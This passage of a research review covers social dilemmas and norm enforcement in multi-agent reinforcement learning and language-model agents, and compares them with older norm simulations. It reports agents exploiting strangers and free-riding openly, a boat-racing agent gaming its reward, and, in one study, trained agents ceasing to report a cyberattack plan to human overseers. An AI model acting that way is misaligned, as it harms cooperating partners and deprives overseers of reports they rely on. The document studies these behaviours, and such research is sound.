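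Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards. The problem was worst with hand-written policies. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered what policies people might write by hand.

The organisers proposed several changes for future contests. Ranking teams game by game would stop a team from winning through a few very high scores, as the top two did despite performing very poorly in other games. More varied final scenarios would be harder to prepare for. The organisers also wanted to judge entries by several measures of welfare, including the background agents' reward. Leibo and colleagues had suggested this last measure in 2021 as a sign of how agents might affect people, but the contest did not use it for ranking.

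Counting the background agents' reward would have exposed the attacks on strangers, but that reward may also be high because the background agents are exploiting the agents being tested. In 2021, prosocial agents greatly raised the background agents' reward in Chicken, probably in part because some background agents could exploit them. A contest that added this reward to the score might therefore favour agents that let others exploit them. It would be safer to report the two rewards separately, along with how the background agents behaved.

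A later analysis supports the organisers' doubts about the ranking. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated how strong each entry was in different social abilities, using the teams' scores and labels for the abilities each scenario required. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, while some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better at cooperating. The estimates depend on how accurately people labelled the scenarios, and Tešić and colleagues recommend better labels.

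### A contest for language-model agents

The successor contest in 2024 used stories instead of video games. It ran on Concordia, a program in which agents based on language models describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "game master", also based on a language model, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

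The five settings were a reality show whose contestants played social dilemmas, friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. As in Melting Pot, agents could be residents or visitors and did not know whom they would meet. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for others too, which left less to gain from excluding strangers. A few scenarios included uncooperative strangers to test whether agents could protect themselves.

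The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams could not win by paying for a stronger one. Teams wrote only the program around the model. This program could store memories, make calculations or prompt the model to consider others' goals.

On 14 held-out scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, the skill closest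 to sanctioning.

The ranking depended heavily on which partners the agents played with. After the main evaluation, the five highest-rated agents and the baseline played one another. The agent that had placed fourth in the main evaluation won. The previous first-place agent came last by the same rating method, below the baseline, although other ways of counting put it fourth.

Two teams built agents designed to detect copies of themselves, much as the Melting Pot winners had. One agent was meant to cooperate with its copies, and the other changed its strategy when the agents around it appeared to be colluding. The approach did not work well here, and the two agents finished 20th and 23rd in a table of 26 that included the baseline.

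Some participants' agents had scored much higher during development than in the final, which suggests that the participants had fitted them too closely to the practice scenarios. Other failures came from the underlying model, Gemma 2, such as when agents lost track of their goals or said one thing and did another. Gemma 2 was small even in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

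### What faster simulation changes

Training in Melting Pot is slow, which discourages researchers from repeating experiments. *SocialJax*, a suite that Guo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, trains agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot's baselines in RLlib, a common reinforcement learning library.

The speedup comes from running thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. A single copy runs slower than the original. The table gives game steps per second when agents act at random.

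| Game | Original, one copy | *SocialJax*, one copy | *SocialJax*, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Harvest, open map | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| Cleanup | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |

Guo and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps in Coins in under three hours, on a machine with one graphics processor and 14 processor cores. Based on shorter runs, they estimate that the same training would take about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 hours with another library, Stable-Baselines3. The comparison is not exact, because *SocialJax* agents receive a grid of numbers instead of a picture. This simplification may not matter much, since the organisers of the 2023 contest found no significant difference in performance when they reduced each square of the picture to a single pixel.

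Three RLlib runs of Coins would take 450 hours, enough time for about 150 runs in *SocialJax*. More runs are useful because groups of learning agents can turn out very differently under the same rules. For example, one of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups learned a norm and then went back completely to free-riding. If an outcome occurs in one run out of twenty, a researcher who does three runs has an 86 percent chance of missing it. With 60 runs, the chance falls to about 5 percent. More runs also make averages more precise, since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs.

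Faster experiments are easier to repeat, but researchers still have to repeat them. Guo and colleagues list a single random seed, the number that determines the chance events in a run, in their settings for Cleanup. To find out whether a result depends on a peculiarity of the map or the algorithm, researchers also have to vary those.

*SocialJax* has nine environments but, unlike Melting Pot, no set of held-out strangers. It measures total reward, counts of behaviour such as cleaning, and the payoffs in Schelling diagrams. The diagrams give some evidence about unfamiliar partners because they mix cooperators and defectors that trained separately. In the open orchard, one defector was enough to severely reduce the other agents' harvest, since it took the last apples in the patches that the cooperators had spared. In the orchard with two closed rooms, doing this much damage took more than one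 defector, because a defector that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other.

### The best results so far

No one appears to have published new results for the whole Melting Pot suite since 2022, so it is hard to name a current record. In the four contest games, the 2023 finalists set the record, and the hand-written policies scored highest. Guo and colleagues note that the versions of the algorithms used for the 2022 results are not public, which makes those results hard to reproduce.

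Later studies each use a small part of the suite, and some change the protocol. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent on 30 scenarios in four environments, without telling it what strategies its partners used. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trained agents on five substrates and tested them on a sixth, so its agents faced an unfamiliar game, which Melting Pot deliberately avoids. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026) reported the best result among the methods it compared in a two-player mining game with three of the official bots. The paper warns against comparing this result directly with its results in other test suites, because those used different kinds of partner.

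### What the tests leave out

Melting Pot measures how much reward a trained population earns in a familiar environment when some of the other players are unfamiliar. This is a much harder test than playing with training partners, but the unfamiliar players are still bots designed to behave in particular ways. Success with them does not guarantee success with people, whose behaviour is less uniform. Melting Pot's video games also leave out conversation, while Concordia's scenarios consist only of text.

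The bots' policies are fixed, which matters especially for research on sanctions because many of the sanctions in earlier sections worked by gradually changing what other agents learned to do. A bot may retaliate or reciprocate within a game if its designers trained or scripted it to, but it does not learn from one game to the next. An agent that punishes a free-riding bot in Melting Pot gives up reward to do so, but the bot will free-ride again in the next game.

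## Language models in the same dilemmas

A reinforcement learning agent starts Harvest with random moves and needs many games to get good at finding apples. A language model can play sensibly from the first move because its training text contains many descriptions of orchards, fishing quotas and free-riders. It can also give reasons for its moves and adapt by writing notes to itself, without changing its weights. Experiments with language models are therefore quick to run but harder to interpret, because a model that punishes a free-rider may only be copying what people do in its training text.

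Researchers use language models in these dilemmas either as players that choose their own moves, as in the Concordia contest, or as programmers that write the code all the players run.

### Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules

A model's training data may include descriptions of Cleanup and Harvest. *OpenSocialJax*, the October 2026 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, reduces this problem by hiding some of the rules and changing them from one test to the next.

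In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and an agent has to pick up two tools in the right order to clean it. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs work, which allows 57,657,600 sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its value and how fast it regrows, and there are about 60 million possible sets of rules. The prompts do state the basic facts of each dilemma: in OpenCleanup, apples need a clean river, and in OpenHarvest, a patch eaten bare never recovers.

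Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each on three sets of hidden rules per game. In each test, five copies of one model played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. The copies could not talk to each other, and the prompt stated that only an agent's own score counted. After each trial, every agent condensed its notes into a short list of lessons for the next one. The table gives the results for OpenHarvest.

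| Model | Mean reward per agent | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 72% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 52% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 46% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 35% |

Every team exhausted the orchard before the trial ended. Only the top two models clearly beat a simple greedy script. Most models had learned a similar share of the hidden values by the fifth trial, so the gap in performance comes mainly from how they used that knowledge.

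Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer than the others. After the first trial, one of its agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial, but from the third trial on, almost all the agents decided that restraint was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The prompt did not mention that the rivals were copies of the same model.

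In OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues tracked how widely the agents shared the cleaning. If agent i does a share sᵢ of the work, the effective number of cleaners is

1 / Σ sᵢ²

The value is 2 if two agents each do half the cleaning, and 5 if five agents do equal amounts. It fell over the trials for nearly every model. That could mean only that the agents had divided the labour, so Guo and colleagues also looked at total cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both cleaning and rewards high. Both GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in the fifth trial than in the second, which suggests free-riding.

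In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without cleaning anything, while a teammate cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing. The agents described their free-riding openly in their notes. One lesson from the same model reads, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Hughes and colleagues had attributed their selfish learners' failure to both the collective action problem and credit assignment. Here the prompt stated the link between cleaning and apples, and the agents still left the work to others, so the conflict of interest is enough to cause the failure.

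Guo and colleagues also ran teams of five different models. In OpenCleanup, one cooperator could keep the river clean, and Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning even after noting that another agent never cleaned. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but Claude earned far less than it did in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, Claude could not protect the apples from the other four agents. It soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard collapsed as quickly as it did for the weaker models.

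No model fully resolved either dilemma. Each game had only three sets of rules, so the exact ranking of the models in the middle of the table means little.

### GovSim and its successors

GovSim, the best-known earlier benchmark, has no map and represents the shared resource as a single number. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons from a full lake and it will refill. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

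Of the 15 models Piatti and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for all 12 months in only 8 of 15 runs. Many models ruined it in the first month. When the agents could not talk to each other, overuse by the stronger models rose by about 22 percent. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

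Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory to tell it that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which made groups last four months longer on average. They present this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. But the sentence also gives the agent the safe limit, so some of the gain may come from the agent not having to calculate it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves out both this hint and the conversations to test whether agents can coordinate without such help.

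Recent studies still use GovSim but have changed its rules so much that their scores cannot be ranked against the 2024 results. In a similar game with four agents, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that agents with equal power kept the shared pool near its maximum, while unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, required each agent to obtain seven units of fish per round or drop out. When fish were plentiful, groups completed 12 rounds without anyone dropping out in 52.5 percent of runs across eight models, several of them small. When agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them, the figure was 75 percent, although the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed everyone, almost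 every group failed with or without laws.

### Joining a group that can punish

The original GovSim agents could scold an overfisher but not fine one. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models fine each other in a 15-round public goods game played by seven copies of the same model. Each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

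Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens from a separate allowance. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. Unspent tokens counted towards an agent's own payoff, so agents still had an incentive for second-order free-riding. The table compares some of the models with people who had played a similar game.

| Players | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
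|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama cooperated as much as people did, but almost entirely through rewards. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, generally contributed less. The least cooperative, o1-mini, contributed at most a quarter of its tokens in 69 percent of cases, and one of its stated reasons was that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

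These models differed in more than reasoning, and two of the reasoning models had only one run each. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, made a closer comparison by testing pairs of models from the same company. In a single-round public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Cooperation fell from 100 to 2 in Google's pair, but only from 99 to 93 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used extended thinking. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps cut its cooperation to 33 percent.

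Keeping the money pays more in a single round, so these models were reasoning correctly about their own payoff. But over ten rounds, members of all-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, compared with about 3,900 in all-GPT-4o groups.

Later results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. In *OpenSocialJax*, Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before each move and was the best at sustaining cooperation, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran without reasoning and was among the free-riders. In Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All of those successes involved removing members, so the increase is better evidence of planning than of generosity.

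### When the model writes the players' code

A programmer can solve some of these games without any player learning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked a language model to write a Python program that controls all ten agents in Gathering or Cleanup. The program can read the entire state of the game, including parts an ordinary player could not see. The model revised the program three times, each time after receiving its code and the results of a test.

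Some models received only the average reward. Others also received the four group measures of Perolat and colleagues (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace) with a short definition of each. The goal in both kinds of prompt was the highest reward per agent. The table shows the group's total reward per step.

| Game and programmer | Average reward only | With group measures |
|---|---|---|
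| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |

The extra information made little difference in Gathering but helped in Cleanup. Gallego argues that a low reward in Cleanup can have two opposite causes. Apples stop growing if too few agents clean, and the group wastes effort if too many do, since each cleaning shot lowers the agent's reward by 1 in this version. The average reward can be the same in both cases, but low sustainability points to too little cleaning and low equality to too much. When given the group measures, the models wrote programs that sent more agents to clean as pollution rose. Gallego's explanation fits the results, but each condition had only three runs, and the ranges overlapped.

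In May 2026, Gallego's *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* automated the next level up. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the programming model received, and kept the changes that improved a chosen score. In some runs the score was the group's total reward, and in others it was the reward of the worst-off agent. These are the averages for Cleanup:

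| Programmer and goal | Group reward per step | Worst-off agent's reward per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original set-up | 1.93 | −159 |
| Gemini, highest total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini, best for the worst-off | 3.16 | 290 |
| Sonnet, original set-up | 0.86 | −151 |
| Sonnet, highest total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Sonnet, best for the worst-off | 2.57 | 179 |

When only the total mattered, the programs made some agents clean permanently, at a heavy loss to those agents. When the goal was to help the worst-off, the coding agent added a fairness rule in all four runs, and in three of them the rule was to take turns. Its template gives each agent a changing number:

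(agent's number + completed periods) mod n

Suppose ten agents are numbered 0 to 9, n is 10, a period lasts 100 steps, and agents clean whenever the result is 0, 1 or 2. Every agent then cleans for exactly three periods in a 1,000-step game. With Gemini, this kind of fairness barely reduced the group's reward.

Gallego cautions that this is cooperation by joint design, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. One program controls everyone, so no agent can decide to skip its turn. Testing whether self-interested agents would keep to the rota would require letting one agent run different code while the other nine followed it. In the fair Gemini version, agents earned about 316 each. An agent that never cleaned would probably earn more, because it would lose no reward on cleaning shots and have more time to eat, while the others kept the river nearly as clean. Gallego leaves programs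 that differ between agents to future work. The method suits a fleet with one owner, but it leaves out the conflict between individual and group interests that makes Cleanup a social dilemma.

### Learned sanctioning or remembered norms?

An experiment can show that a model learned to sanction within a game only if the model's punishments change in response to their results. The agents in the berry experiment met that standard, since they began by firing at random and slowly learned whom to hit. Most of the language-model results do not. GPT-4o paid to punish an unfair stranger in 98 of Li and Shirado's 100 third-party trials, but each trial was a single decision, so the model had no chance to learn from the result. The habit must have come from training or from the wording of the prompt. In their repeated games, Li and Shirado did not tell the models the number of rounds, partly because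 the models might have trained on studies of such games.

The public goods game with two groups is harder to judge because it closely follows a published human experiment, whose results may have been in the models' training data. Yet the models tended to reward where people tended to punish, so they were not simply reproducing the human outcome. Training to be helpful and agreeable might explain this difference, but the experiment did not test that.

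Wording can also change a model's willingness to sanction, even without new experience. Rehm had models vote on laws that expelled a member. The same law won 8 percent of votes when its preview named the person who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion came later and the preview named nobody.

*OpenSocialJax* has the best evidence of learning during play, because agents could not have memorised which of the millions of rule sets they would face. They learned which tools worked, who cleaned and whether restraint benefited them, but most of what they learned about cooperation was how to free-ride or give up. OpenHarvest lets an agent zap another, which removes the target for 12 steps. One Claude agent tried this on the worst overharvester and noted that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." Other agents zapped each other early in a trial, when they may just have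 been competing for apples. Guo and colleagues do not report whether zapping ever changed how much any agent took.

Further training can change such habits, though not always for the better. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in teams that shared a single reward. Cooperation in collective-action games did not improve uniformly. In a test where other agents urged the team to join a cyberattack, the model's agents kept refusing, but the share of runs in which they reported the plan to human overseers fell from 77 percent early in training to zero by the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting, but they did not test that explanation.

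## What deep reinforcement learning added to earlier norm simulations

Researchers were simulating norms and punishment three decades before Harvest and Cleanup, using agents so simple that two numbers could fully describe each one. They studied whether punishment can sustain cooperation, who will punish others when doing so leaves them worse off, and which norms last. A result from deep reinforcement learning counts as an addition only if those earlier models had not already produced it.

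### Axelrod's norms game

In 1986, Axelrod defined a norm as existing where people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting differently. The definition used for learning agents is similar. Axelrod's norms game has 20 players. Each in turn gets a chance to defect, which earns the defector 3 points and makes every other player lose 1. The defector knows the probability *S*, a random number between 0 and 1, that any given player will see the defection. A player that sees a defection can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector.

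Each player has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects whenever its boldness is greater than *S*, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Each trait has eight possible values, so there are only 64 kinds of player. The players do not learn. After four rounds, the program adds up their payoffs, gives the most successful two offspring each and the least successful none, and occasionally changes traits at random.

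Punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, and cooperators who don't punish avoid that loss, so vengefulness tends to die out and boldness then spreads. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes, but he correctly concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse.

He then added a metanorm, under which players also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. The punisher again loses 2 and the punished player loses 9, and the same vengefulness trait governs both kinds of punishment. The norm held in all five runs, which suggested a solution to second-order free-riding.

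### Why the metanorm fails in the long run

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both of Axelrod's models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the metanorm had almost always worked, as Axelrod reported, but over longer periods the norm usually collapsed.

The norm collapses because its success in deterring defection removes the pressure to stay vengeful. If everyone is fully vengeful, a defector can expect 3 − 171*S*, since each of 19 players may take 9 from it, while each of the others can expect −1 − 2*S*. The defector therefore comes out ahead only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 percent, so the only remaining defections are ones that are rarely seen. A player that lets such a defection pass is equally hard to catch. If *S* is 1 percent, that player saves 2 by not punishing and loses only 18 × 0.01 × 9 =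 1.62 on average. Forgiving players therefore gain a small advantage, vengefulness falls and boldness rises. When nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs and can drift downwards by chance.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed the settings one at a time:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | norm collapses much sooner |
| Metanorm costs cut to a tenth (0.2 and 0.9) | norm collapses quickly |
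| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of players | norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | norm survives in almost all runs |

They consider the smaller metanorm costs more realistic, because people who complain about a latecomer seldom complain as much about colleagues who kept quiet. With Axelrod's numbers, a player could gain at most 3 per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 by failing to punish others. The last result, though counterintuitive, arises because a larger temptation leads players to defect when they are more likely to be seen, so players that fail to punish are caught more often.

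Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod, since nobody in 1986 had the computing power for such tests.

### Punishment that can uphold anything

Boyd and Richerson studied the problem mathematically in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. In their model, punishers also punish anyone who fails to punish a defector, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on without end. Once this strategy is common, a player does best by following the rule, whatever it requires. The review *Punishment* credits them with the conclusion that punishment can stabilise any behaviour within a group.

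Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, accept the logic but doubt that people punish in an endless chain. In their own model, a few stages of punishment are enough if people have a slight tendency to copy the majority. When almost everyone cooperates, punishers have little to do, so non-punishers save very little and mild conformity can outweigh the saving. The weight on conformity must exceed roughly

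error rate × (cost of punishing / cost of being punished)

If people make mistakes 1 percent of the time and punishing lowers a person's payoff half as much as being punished does, the threshold for conformity's weight is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without punishment, that weight would have to be above 0.5 to sustain cooperation.

### Learning agents in 1996

The players in these models copy or inherit their strategies, but some earlier agents learned by reinforcement. *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) used Q-learning, which deep Q-networks later extended. Some of its agents stored scores in a table, and others used small neural networks with a memory.

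All of the agents learned to play optimally against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation with Tit-for-Tat is worth 30 and constant defection is worth 13. The agents had more trouble against another learning agent, partly because its behaviour kept changing. Agents that used tables, had longer histories and explored for longer did best.

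Researchers had already studied independent learners in social dilemmas, and the difficulty of learning while a partner also learns, about twenty years before 2017. Those earlier agents could store what they learned in a table only because they had so little to observe. In Gathering, each observation consists of 1,008 numbers (three colour values for each of 336 squares), so no table could list every possible observation.

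### Comparing the old and new models

Mahmoud and colleagues list four common ways to represent norms in earlier simulations: logical statements about obligations, condition-and-action rules, binary strings, and single choices in a game. In most such models, an agent complies simply by choosing to. Leibo and colleagues instead made agents learn how to comply, which they argue the usual methods for simulating matrix games cannot handle. This requirement affected their results. Larger networks increased defection in Gathering but reduced it in Wolfpack, even though both games can have Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs.

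Punishing is just as easy in Axelrod's game, where a player that chooses to punish always succeeds. In the berry experiment of Köster and colleagues, agents had to learn to punish accurately before others had a reason to obey, and an otherwise useless extra taboo sped this up by giving them practice. Galan and Izquierdo's result with the larger temptation partly anticipates this, because more frequent violations also help a norm there. But extra violations help in the metanorms game by exposing players that are unwilling to punish, rather than by teaching agents how to punish, as in the berry experiment.

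Agents in the older models also make fewer kinds of mistakes. Henrich and Boyd's agents fail to cooperate or punish by accident, at a rate the modeller chooses, and Axelrod's players never punish anyone who has kept both the norm and the metanorm. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents punished neighbours that only looked like free-riders, a mistake that depended on what the agents could see. Other mistakes require only learning. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's Prisoner's Dilemma, which had no map, agents kept punishing cooperators because they had met too few defectors to learn the difference. Learners like those of 1996 might have made the same mistake if they had been able to punish.

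Exclusion is a clearer example of what deep reinforcement learning added. Punished players in Axelrod's game lose points but stay in place, so nobody can gain by driving others away. In the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, agents could remove one another with a beam, and the harvest recovered when they did. When only one agent had the beam, it learned to hold a territory. The environment included the beam but no rule about territory and no reward for holding one.

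Some earlier norm simulations already placed players in a spatial setting. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) simulated players that interact only with their neighbours, and studied when cooperators that leave punishment to others die out. But each player follows one of four fixed strategies, so it cannot develop new ways to use the space around it.

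Deep reinforcement learning made the timing of penalties matter. In the experiments of Hughes and colleagues, guilt and envy stopped helping when the signals arrived late. Axelrod's program cannot produce this result because it only adds up payoffs at the end of each generation, after four rounds, so a penalty has the same effect on selection whether it arrives in the first round or the last.

Deep reinforcement learning added less to the testing of agents with strangers. Galan and Izquierdo had checked mathematically whether a population could resist a single mutant with any combination of boldness and vengefulness, which covers more cases than any collection of Melting Pot bots. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe "open" communities in which a visiting agent has to detect the local norms. But a mutant in Axelrod's game can differ only in how readily it defects or punishes, whereas the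 agents of Stastny and colleagues could fail with a stranger that was also trying to cooperate, because the two had learned different ideas of a fair outcome.

### The case that little was added

One could argue that designers still largely determine the outcome. They supply the beam, the colours that mark offenders, the shared rewards and the dislike of inequality, so any norm that results is partly their design. The older models have the same weakness. Axelrod's metanorm works only because one trait controls both punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm could not last without that link, because players could then obey it and leave its enforcement to others.

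The objection is strongest on Axelrod's main question, which is why anyone would punish others when doing so leaves them worse off. Agents in the berry experiment and the Classifier Norm Model punish because the designers reward them for it, and envious agents punish to reduce a penalty that the designers added. Selfish agents use the time-out beam mainly to get a rival's apples. So far, deep reinforcement learning studies have more often avoided the problem of second-order free-riding than explained how groups overcome it.

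Several prominent findings from deep reinforcement learning repeat earlier results. Researchers knew long before 2017 that self-interested agents can ruin a commons. In Vinitsky and colleagues' simulations, some groups enforced the planting of blue berries even though no member preferred them, which illustrates Boyd and Richerson's conclusion that punishment can sustain almost any behavior. The simulations also add to Boyd and Richerson's explanation of why established rules last by showing one way a group can arrive at a poor rule by accident.

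Even the idea of agents that track a norm through other people's reactions predates the work with deep reinforcement learning. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) simulated agents that weigh their own payoff against the "salience" of a norm, which each agent updates from what others do and say. They compared the simulation with an experiment in which groups of four people played a public goods game. Late in the phase when players could react to one another, those who could both fine others and send messages about what one should contribute gave an average of 14.5 of their 20 tokens, compared with 10.7 with fines alone and 9.9 with messages alone. In the simulation, too, fines with messages produced more cooperation than fines alone and required less punishment.

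No deep reinforcement learning study of norms described so far has been compared with human data as closely as the 2013 agents were. But those agents had the norm of cooperating built in and only had to judge how much it mattered, whereas agents with the Classifier Norm Model had to work out the norm from pictures and punishments.

Computing time is a more serious problem because it limits the number of runs. Galan and Izquierdo ran each model 1,000 times, while Vinitsky and colleagues ran one game 20 times and the other ten times, and Köster and colleagues used 15 populations for each set of rules. Faster software only partly solves this. Coins is one of the fastest games in *SocialJax*, but at about three hours per run, 1,000 runs would still occupy one machine for four months.

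The length of a run matters as much as the number of runs. Axelrod's simulations ran for 100 generations, which was enough to show the short term accurately but gave a misleading picture of the long term. Nobody knows what most groups of agents in deep reinforcement learning experiments would do if researchers kept training them. One of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups had already gone back to free-riding before training stopped.

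Such results are also much harder to check mathematically. Galan and Izquierdo could show that starting conditions don't matter in the long run, because mutation can turn any population into any other. They could also plot the expected direction of change on two axes, whereas even the small networks in Gathering have tens of thousands of parameters.

Finally, the results depend on settings. The orchard recovered in one version of Harvest but not in another, and envy helped one group while a group of seven inequity-averse agents scored far below zero. Results from the metanorms game are at least as sensitive, so this is not a reason to prefer the older models, although mapping their sensitivity takes far less computation. Some of the newer results do hold across settings. Selfish learners have done badly in Harvest and Cleanup with several algorithms, and most language models overused the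 orchard too.

### What the older models could not have found

A fair test of what deep reinforcement learning added is whether a result could have come from a model in which complying and punishing are single choices with fixed payoffs. Such a model could have produced the ruined commons, the stable bad norm and the failure of unrewarded punishment. It could also have produced much of what matrix-game studies found about reputation and penalties, though some of those findings require agents that learn.

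Four results could not have come from earlier norm simulations: the effect of delaying a social motive, the unplanned use of territory, the need to practise punishing, and the opposite effects of network size in games with similar payoffs. A modeller using the earlier methods could have reproduced any of them afterwards, for example by adding a chance that a punishment misses and lowering that chance with practice, but would first have had to know that practice mattered.

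The evidence for these four findings is uneven. The delay experiment is the most convincing because it changed only the timing of the signal, and the benefit disappeared in both games. The territory result clearly shows that territorial behaviour can arise, but later work gives little reason to think it is common, since selfish agents in *SocialJax* gained almost nothing from closed rooms that they could have defended. The evidence that practice helps comes from one research group's experiment, in which every offence left the same mark. The network-size result comes from only two sizes in two games.

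## Can this work inform the alignment of AI systems?

Some of the researchers who built these games think the games bear on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people they affect would want. They argue that most human rules are unwritten, and that newcomers learn them by noticing what other people punish and praise. In their view, AI systems will need the same skill as they increasingly act among people and other AI systems, and simulated societies are a place to study it.

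### The vase that the contract doesn't mention

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker should do in every possible situation. Economists have long recognised that people can rarely write one, because nobody can foresee every situation, describe it unambiguously and check afterwards what happened. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent earned them by circling the same targets without finishing the race.

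Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward depends on the vase. A person hired on the same terms walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. They call this knowledge common sense "about what actions society will sanction".

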